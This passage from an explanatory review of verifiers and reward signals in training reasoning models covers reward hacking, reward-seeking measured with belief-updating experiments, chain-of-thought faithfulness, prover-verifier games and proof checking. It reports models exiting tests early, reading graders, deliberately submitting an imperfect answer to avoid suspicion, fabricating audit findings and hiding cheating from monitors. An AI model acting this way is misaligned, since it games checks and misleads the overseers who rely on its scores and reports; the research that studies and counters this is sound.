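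Best-of-n can move only a limited distance along this curve, because its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. That limit is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples, and doubling it would take roughly 370,000 samples. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can go well past the peak if training runs long enough. The experiment measured general preferences about answers to instructions, not the correctness of reasoning, so its curves may not apply to mathematics or code.

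### When training rewards the mistake

If a verifier wrongly accepts one attempt in a thousand, the error rarely affects a search over eight candidates. Reinforcement learning, however, rewards such attempts whenever they appear, which makes similar attempts more common and leads to reward hacking.

The formula for the ceiling also helps explain which questions are most likely to reinforce a hack. With a 0/1 reward and a small KL penalty, a perfectly trained generator would produce almost only solutions that the verifier accepts, in the same relative proportions as the starting model. Suppose the starting model uses a hack in one of every 1,000 attempts, and the hack always passes. On a question the model solves honestly 25% of the time, 99.6% of the accepted solutions are honest. On a question it solves honestly once in 10,000 attempts, hacks outnumber honest solutions ten to one. Training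 on the hardest questions therefore mostly reinforces the hack. Because the generator uses the same parameters for every question, it may then use the hack on questions it could have solved.

Models can exploit even rule-based checkers. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model being trained on programming tasks had learned to make programs exit with a success code before all the tests had run.

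Some later models have found or read the checker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of o3 that found a grading script in its workspace. The script checked for a particular way of parsing text, so the model added code that did this to a program that didn't need it. Versions of o3 searched for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to measure this behaviour.

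Højmark and colleagues also collect cases involving other models from 2026. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

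Using a model as the judge gives the generator more ways to earn an undeserved score. Zhao and colleagues showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that judges comparing answers with a reference solution often accepted a response that was only a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". They found this weakness when a generator began, during training, to write little more than such openings.

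In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, the generator, to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other measured whether Haiku had identified a behaviour they had planted. Haiku learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

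A generator can also exploit its own judgement. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, using the model's own 0-to-9 ratings of its answers as rewards. The rating earned a reward only for being a valid number, so training did not directly favour generous ratings. But it favoured highly rated answers, and in one of the 60 runs, the model learned to say that its answer was complete and deserved "a full Band 10/10". Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and the prompts were mostly questions about the model itself, not reasoning problems.

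### Does training make models care about the grader?

A model might learn separate tricks for separate graders, or learn to work out what a grader rewards and produce that. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its user behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. Neither set of documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Fine-tuning also avoided stating the preferences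 in the prompt, where the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

Reversing both preferences is important because, if the documents covered only the grader's taste, a model trying to help users might assume that users shared it. This happened in early experiments.

Let R₁ be the rate of a behaviour when the model believes that the grader prefers it and users do not, and R₂ the rate under the opposite beliefs. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

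log[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log[R₂/(1 − R₂)],

which is positive if the model tends to side with the grader. As a check, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right one each time.

They then applied it to versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as the run continued, though the trend varied between tasks. When the conflict in the documents was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

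The researchers also tested whether the model would break an explicit promise to be honest in order to complete a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke the promise about as often after reading that the grader rewarded task completion as it did before reading any documents. Its behaviour changed only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version became more honest with either set of documents, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

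Training gpt-oss-120b to exploit faulty tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. These results are for experimental versions, and OpenAI's later training may have changed the tendency in the released o3.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt made during a training course, did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. The two training runs differ in too many ways to say why the results differ.

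A possible explanation for the trend in o3 comes from how reinforcement learning selects habits. In the simplest case, a single parameter sets the log-odds that a model uses a habit. If p is the habit's current rate, the gradient of the average reward for this parameter is

p(1 − p)(average reward with the habit − average reward without it).

A habit therefore spreads if it earns more reward than the alternatives, slowly while it is rare and faster as it becomes common. Suppose training has 10,000 updates, divided equally among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 updates to develop if there are ten kinds, but only ten if there are 1,000. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can raise the score on every kind of task, so all 10,000 updates can reinforce it.

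*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal account of such pressures. It explains why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning in terms of measurable quantities. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, with computation held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

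*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. The rarer reward-seeking was before training, the more varied the tasks had to be for it to take over, and the required variety roughly followed a power law. If this holds for real models, developers face a trade-off, because varying the training tasks to make skills carry over to new problems could also help reward-seeking take over.

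### Remedies and the evidence for them

Among remedies for overrated candidates in search, a better scorer has the most direct support. When Dalal and colleagues changed only the scorer, keeping the same generators and search, losses for Llama and Mistral became gains. Their formula also implies that halving the noise, which raises Δ/σ from 1.5 to 3, increases the largest useful pool from about 4 candidates to 91. They also propose subtracting the estimated bias from the top score but have not tested this. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score would not change their order, so a correction could help only in comparisons between pools of different sizes.

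Softer selection limits the damage from any single overrated candidate. Voting among the top-ranked solutions helped Cobbe and colleagues. Accepting or resampling steps helped Fadeeva and colleagues beat beam search, though part of their gain may come from using two kinds of score. Softer selection can't help when the verifier overrates most of the solutions that share a wrong answer.

A KL penalty is meant to keep the generator close to text that the verifier can judge, but the evidence for it is weak. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the starting model, a penalty gave no better true score than stopping training earlier, although they cautioned that the result might depend on their settings. The penalty also doesn't distinguish hacks from honest solutions, so it keeps a hack rare only if the hack was rare compared with honest solutions in the starting model.

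Retraining the verifier addresses a different problem, in which the generator's text drifts away from the verifier's training data. *RL Tango* provides some evidence for training the two models together, since its generator did worse with a frozen verifier than with none. Zhao and colleagues made their judge far more robust by adding 20,000 solution openings, labelled as wrong, to its training data. But a fix like this covers only exploits developers have already found, and DeepSeek's researchers considered repeated retraining too resource-intensive for R1.

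Rosu and Wang made the reward harder to exploit by having the judge compare two investigations of the same model instead of scoring each one separately. They also had to include models with no problems to find, so that Haiku, the model being trained, would not learn to report problems everywhere. In the best setup, where half the training used such models, Haiku scored 72.7 for investigation quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never raised a false alarm.

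Developers can also add a monitor that detects hacks and penalises them, but the generator may then learn hacks that the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues cite policies that learned to impersonate their judges (*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, 2026). They instead let the generator learn from detected hacks, but confine those updates to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this method could also remove hacks that the monitor had missed, and the generator still learned the intended task. They have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

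None of these methods has been proven to fix reward-seeking. A more accurate grader removes opportunities to cheat, but a model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict still earns full reward, so training does not discourage the prediction. Højmark and colleagues discuss inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits the exploit so that using it no longer goes against instructions. This partly reduces the harm, but models trained this way can still generalise badly.

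## Does a correct answer show that the reasoning was sound?

A correct answer does not show that every written step is valid, or that the model used those steps to reach it. Suppose a generator wrongly expands 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 to 3x + 12 = 2x + 5 and simplifies this to x + 12 = 5. It then adds 12 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, and gets x = 17. This answer is correct because the two sign errors cancel.

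The written reasoning could also be valid but have no effect on the answer. A model that had memorised the problem might answer 17 whatever it wrote first. Researchers therefore need to test validity and influence separately. A person or a proof checker can judge whether a step is valid. To find out whether the text influenced the answer, they have to cut or change the text and see whether the answer changes.

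### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first comprehensive comparison of training on answers and training on reasoning steps. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on the GSM8K problems. One version learned to imitate every step of human-written solutions. Another started from five worked examples and trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, as in *STaR*. Annotators then took 200 solutions with right answers from each version and looked for wrong steps.

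| What the generator trained on | How it chose its answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Its own solutions, picked by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
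| Human solutions, then steps picked by a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers gave almost the same final accuracy as imitating people, but the solutions that reached correct answers contained more faulty steps. One question asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day, then doubled this because "there are 2 days in a day" and reached the right answer, 12.

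The outcome reward model reduced faulty steps even though it had learned only from final answers. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer and comparing it with the one given. They caution that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where wrong steps may be more likely to lead to a right answer.

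The figures for faulty steps are rough because annotators often disagreed. For the version with a rate of 19.8%, both annotators found an error in 7.9% of solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. The small differences between the best methods therefore mean little.

Models also reach right answers through unsound reasoning on harder problems. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small Qwen3 model trained on final answers and found six kinds of unsound reasoning behind its correct answers. The most common was using a rule without checking that it applied, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another was coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears with no derivation. The researchers suspect that memorisation contributes to these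 steps. When they made the model answer without working, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds.

They also tested leading models on 32 questions for which the small model had used unsound reasoning every time it answered correctly. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. Because the researchers selected the questions this way, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

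Mang and colleagues then rewarded the small model for its whole solution, scored against a rubric for each problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound, correct solution among 1,024 samples rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Including correct answers reached by unsound reasoning would have raised that share by 21.3 points, compared with 31.2 before.

A solution can contain a faulty step and still be sound. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied texts, reports that 49.5% of solutions with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. In some of them, the model had corrected its mistake. Automatic checks also flag errors that aren't there. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, 7 of the 15 errors that a model judge flagged in solutions with correct answers were real.

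### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether training on final answers makes models rely on what they write. Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning, cuts the chain of thought short after each token and forces the model to answer at once. If pₖ is the probability of the model's eventual answer after k of the T tokens, the score is

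(1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model gives 17 a probability of 0.9 from the first token to the last. The score is 0, because the text changed nothing. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the text and 0.9 for the second, the score is about 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms).

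The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the text contains enough information to reach an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the chain of thought and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the remaining steps, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, so the solution with two cancelling sign errors could score well on both, since a reader who followed it exactly would also get 17.

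Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on 40 tasks with automatic checkers, including logic puzzles, geometry and matrix manipulation. For the main three-billion-parameter model, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In an extreme case, the Llama model's entire reasoning for a number puzzle became "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions.

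This is probably because the models didn't need to reason in writing on many of these tasks. The researchers also trained separate models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended low, these models scored about five points higher on average than the ones that wrote out their reasoning. On the other tasks, the models that wrote out their reasoning scored 18 points higher. The hardest problems in the MATH collection also seem to need written reasoning. Training on them raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

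A little supervised training before reinforcement learning made a large difference. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote step-by-step explanations, as if for a student, for eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero. The small model learned to imitate these explanations, without the final answers, and then went through the same reinforcement learning.

| Explanations | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
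|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached 50–63% with larger sets of them. Adding either measure to the reward also improved both measures, without using explanations from a stronger model or lowering accuracy. A generator could have earned the sufficiency reward by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such repetition before scoring.

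Even when some of the text matters, a reader may not be able to tell which parts. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 continuations after each step to measure how much that step changed the probability of the model's eventual answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first time, the probability did not change, but the second time the model found a sign error and the probability rose from 52% to 94%.

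The researchers then trained other models to identify the influential steps from the text. These models achieved about half the maximum score that measurement noise allowed on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10–20% of it on correct solutions. A process reward model may therefore struggle to identify which steps of a correct solution deserve credit, though it could still judge whether they are valid.

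A step may be necessary yet have no measured influence on the chance of success, because the generator would almost always write an equivalent step next if that one were missing. Yu and colleagues' test avoids this problem by making the model answer immediately, so it cannot supply the missing step.

### The case for rewarding steps

Uesato and colleagues argue that rewarding steps gives people more control over how a system gets its results. For example, an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction over many conversations could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits when the assistant takes it, a later change in users' preferences cannot raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not give the assistant an incentive to manipulate users.

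The argument depends on where the step scores come from. *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels come from final answers, so a reward based on them is still a reward for results. A human rater who approves a puzzling step because it seems to work is also rewarding results. To rate steps on their merits, people must understand the task. For example, a system that designs chip layouts can learn from measurements of area and power, but judging each of its choices would take detailed expert knowledge.

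Mathematics is a poor test of this argument because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers, so rewarding results already discourages most of them. Manipulating a user, by contrast, may improve the measured result. The mathematics experiments show that feedback on reasoning can make solutions easier to trust by lowering the rate of faulty steps, but they don't test whether it prevents manipulation.

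### Writing for a weaker checker

Developers can reward a generator for solutions that a weaker model can check, instead of rating each step. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using GPT-4-family models and grade-school mathematics. They first rewarded a generator only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

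The game has two phases per round:

1. The verifier, built with about a thousandth of the generator's pre-training compute, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The generator trains in two roles, set by its prompt. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.

The verifier trains on the sneaky solutions in the next round, so the same trick stops working. In the version that worked best, any solution with a below-average verifier score gets a reward of −1. A solution that scores 0.8 above average gets +0.8 if it is correct or incorrect as its role requires, and −0.8 otherwise.

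Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, until they did as well as they had with the original model's solutions. The sneaky solutions became harder for them to judge, although the researchers say this part of the study had design flaws. The training therefore also produces a model good at writing subtle errors, which could help train critics but could also be used to deceive people.

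Training the generator to write readable solutions produced only half the accuracy gain of training it for correctness alone, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax. Training became unstable when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds and the solutions remained hard to read.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found a larger loss of accuracy with small open models. Training for correctness raised accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%, while a similar game reached only 22.3%. They avoided this loss by training a second model to rewrite the first model's solution so that a verifier could check it, while keeping the same answer. Accuracy was then 56.9%. Their experiment reproduces the original game's loss of accuracy but not its benefit to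 people, because they did not test human checkers.

Comparisons between existing models weakly support the same conclusion. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the opening parts of correct reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often they could finish the problem. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, for example, ranked first for accuracy and eleventh for helpfulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. Scores from open reward models did not track helpfulness, so using them as rewards may not make reasoning easier to follow.

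### Pressure on the evidence

Rewarding readable reasoning can make it less useful as evidence of what the model is doing. A model rewarded for convincing a verifier could write a neat justification for an answer it reached in another way. Kirchner and colleagues measured whether people could check the solutions, not whether the solutions showed how the model had found its answers. They warn that any optimisation pressure on the chain of thought might encourage a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not training o1's chain of thought to follow OpenAI's policies.

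The risk that training teaches a model to hide its plans probably depends on what the reward targets. Penalising invalid algebra gives the model little reason to hide them, while penalising suspicious thoughts directly rewards it for doing so. Training on final answers alone leaves the chain of thought unscored, but it still made the reasoning unintelligible in one of these experiments and irrelevant to many answers in another.

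One response is to apply the pressure to a text other than the solver's reasoning. Kim and Lee do this by having a second model rewrite the proof, so the solver's own reasoning only needs to reach the right answer. The rewritten proof can show that the answer is correct, but anyone investigating how the solver found it still has to read the original. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, also left the reasoning alone when they trained a model to fix bugs. They rewarded code that passed its tests and resembled a human programmer's fix, and removed the model's thinking before judging the resemblance. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones.

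Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward the chain of thought for carrying information about the output. For each prompt, they sample several pairs of reasoning and output, and they give a higher reward when an output is more probable after its own reasoning than after the reasoning in the other pairs. No monitor supplies the reward, so the model does not learn to evade a particular one. A penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, which it could otherwise do to create a private code. They tried this on a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. After the training, the monitor detected 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest attempts.

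## How can a verifier judge work that has no answer key?

Proofs, essays and research findings have no final number to compare with a stored answer. Developers have tried to automate the judgement either by having the generator write in a formal language, so that a program can check every step, or by training another model to grade ordinary prose.

Even with an answer key, comparing answers can be difficult. If the key gives the solution of an inequality as x² < 4 and the generator writes −2 < x < 2, the verifier has to treat the two as equivalent. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) wrote 248,000 problems whose answers are objects such as matrices, sets and equations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on these problems several times, changing only the verifier that compared its answers with the key.

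| Verifier used in training | Average benchmark score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.3 |
| Rule-based answer matcher | 16.3 |
| Small model trained to compare answers | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 31.8 |

The small verifier made the generator worse, although it agreed with human graders on 83% of 168 test comparisons, compared with 95% for GPT-OSS-120B. The kind of error probably matters too, because reinforcement learning rewards wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Of the answers the small verifier accepted, 17% were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. But the test is a poor predictor of how well a verifier trains a generator. The researchers chose comparisons on which the rule-based matcher disagreed with OpenAI's o3. The matcher was right on only 6% of them, yet it trained a better generator than the small verifier did.

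### What a proof checker certifies

Lean, the proof checker behind LeanPRM's labels, is also a programming language. A person or a model writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean, and a small core program checks every step, allowing only a short list of axioms. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from those axioms, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

Lean cannot confirm that the theorem states what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but forgets to require that they be prime. Lean will accept a trivial proof, because any such number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1. Other slips are harder to notice. For whole numbers from 0 upwards, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula can mean something different in Lean than it does on paper.

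A generator may learn to exploit this gap during training. If it can edit the statement, the easiest way to earn a reward for an accepted proof is to make the statement trivial.

### Rewarding verified programs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, designed a reward to prevent this. They used program verifiers, mainly Dafny and Nagini, instead of Lean. A verified program has three parts. The specification states what the program must guarantee. For a program that finds a value in a list, one requirement might be that the value does not occur before the returned position. The implementation is the code. The proof annotations are intermediate facts, such as "the value is not among the elements checked so far", that help the verifier prove that the code meets the specification.

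The verifier derives a list of proof obligations from these parts. These are claims it must prove, and it reports any it cannot. In the first task, annotation repair, the model receives the specification and working code and writes the annotations. In the second, code generation, it receives only the specification and writes the rest. It can run the verifier, read the report and revise its work for up to 20 turns.

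To avoid groups of attempts that all fail and teach the model nothing, the researchers give partial credit:

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c,

where r_c is the share of obligations of type c that the model has proved and w_c is the weight of that type. In code generation, guarantees about the result have weight 1, safety checks such as staying inside a list have weight 0.5, and proof that the program stops has weight 0.25. A program that satisfies half the guarantees and all the safety checks, but might run forever, earns (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/1.75, or 0.57. The number of obligations is fixed in advance, so the model cannot improve its score by setting itself easier ones.

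A separate audit compares the submitted specification with the original and checks for commands that make the verifier assume a claim without proof. It adjusts the score as follows.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | Ω + 2, so up to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | Ω, between 0 and 1 |
| Altered specification | Ω − 1, so 0 at most |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
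| Proof that assumes what it should prove | Ω − 3, so −2 at most |

On SWE-Proof, a set of Python programs based on fixes to real software, training raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on annotation repair from 3.1% to 68.8%. Its success rate on code generation rose from 56.3% to 100%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers report whichever saved version of the model did best on the test programs. Both repair figures are multiples of 1/32, so the test may have used only a few dozen programs.

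To test the value of partial credit, Ma and colleagues also trained the model with a simple pass-or-fail reward on DafnyBench, a set of smaller programs. Partial credit helped a lot in code generation (93.5% compared with 71.0%) but hardly at all in annotation repair (76.7% compared with 75.2%). They attribute the benefit to groups in which every attempt fails. But the untrained model succeeded about two-thirds of the time on both tasks, so this does not fully explain why partial credit helped code generation so much more.

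In another experiment, the model also had to repair the original software. After training, 88.1% of its attempts included a fully verified program, but only 72.5% included a repair that passed the project's own tests. The verified program is separate from the repair and describes how the repaired software should behave, so a proof about that program doesn't guarantee that the repair is correct.

### Lean and OpenAI's mathematical results

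Proof checkers have become important because language models now prove theorems that people could not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a large collection of results from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the collection covers 372 of about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and 42% have a complete Lean proof.

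The other results depend on ordinary checking. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues". Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider that normal for mathematics at this level. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

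Later releases show how much of a result a Lean proof can cover. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics. The mathematical result was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves focus. The model produced the proof on 18 October and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. An outside group of scientists was to prepare its own assessment of the physics result.

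In December, OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof aimed at disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers describe a space with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which determines how calculus works on it. One such space would disprove the conjecture. Lean accepted the proof for one such space, according to a public build report described in GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The papers also claim infinitely many exist, which the Lean proof does not cover.

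OpenAI has disclosed little about whether verifiers helped to find these proofs. An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, says that the model found the arguments, people used the model to write them up, and the model then translated them into Lean, so Lean checked finished arguments. For the October collection, OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, the number of problems attempted, and an estimate of the computation, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. It did not say whether a verifier chose among attempts, or whether Lean or a trained judge supplied rewards during training.

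Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, argues that without such details nobody can tell how far the method would work outside mathematics. If the method depends on Lean, it might not transfer to subjects with no proof checker. OpenAI's figures on attempted problems give a rough idea of the failure rate, which Marcus also complained was unknown.

A proof can also be correct without being much use to mathematicians. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and generalised it, and that 722 manuscripts at once overwhelm the few people able to do this. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher's response to one of the ten earlier results, says of that result's Lean proof, "that doesn't give me any understanding". These objections do not cast doubt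 on the theorems Lean has checked, but a reward for passing Lean does not train a generator to explain its ideas. In OpenAI's prover-verifier experiments, a reward for correct answers made solutions unintelligible.

### Training a model to grade proofs

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs without seeing a reference solution, then used it to train a generator.

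They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write solutions. Mathematicians graded a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scored 0. The verifier then learned through reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. If the true grade is s and the verifier predicts s′, its reward is

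R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

as long as it follows the required format. Predicting 1 for a proof graded 0.5 therefore earns 0.5.

Under this reward, if a proof deserves 0, the verifier earns full marks for predicting 0 even when it has overlooked the real error and invented another. The researchers therefore also had mathematicians grade the verifier's written analyses. They used these grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the predicted grade. The verifier's reward became R_score × R_meta, where R_meta is the meta-verifier's score between 0 and 1, so a correct grade supported by an invented fault could earn nothing.

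The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted grades remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned the quality scores, and the verifier was trained to raise them, so some of the gain may come from analyses that score higher without being better.

### Making the generator grade itself

The generator's basic reward is the verifier's grade for its proof. But Shao and colleagues found that when they asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it often declared the proof correct despite errors that the verifier easily found. They therefore rewarded both parts:

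R = 0.76 R_proof + 0.24 R_self.

Here R_proof is the verifier's grade for the proof. R_self is high when the generator's grade for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier gives the generator's written assessment a high score. The table assumes that the written assessment gets the top score, so the rewards for the overconfident responses are upper limits.

| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
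|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof has failed, the generator receives a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming success, and the highest reward for finding and repairing the fault. This encourages the generator to check its work before it finishes.

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took mathematicians longer to find. The researchers gradually automated the grading of new proofs:

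1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m checks, and a majority must confirm the fault.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest grade. If at least k of them survive the checks, the proof receives that grade.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives, the proof receives a grade of 1. The system discards any remaining cases or sends them to mathematicians.

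Repeated analysis can find faults that a single analysis usually misses. If 16 independent analyses each have a 20% chance of finding a fault, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. Checking a reported fault is also easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, this process of repeated analysis and checking replaced human grading entirely. The researchers say that its grades agreed well with mathematicians' grades but give no figures.

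### Searching for a proof

On hard problems, the final model searches for a proof by acting as both generator and verifier. It starts by writing 64 proofs and analysing each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 proofs with the highest average grades and pairs each with eight analyses, preferring those that report faults. It writes a revised proof from each proof-analysis pair, up to 512 per round. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

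Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120. The best human contestant, who had a few hours and one attempt, scored 90.

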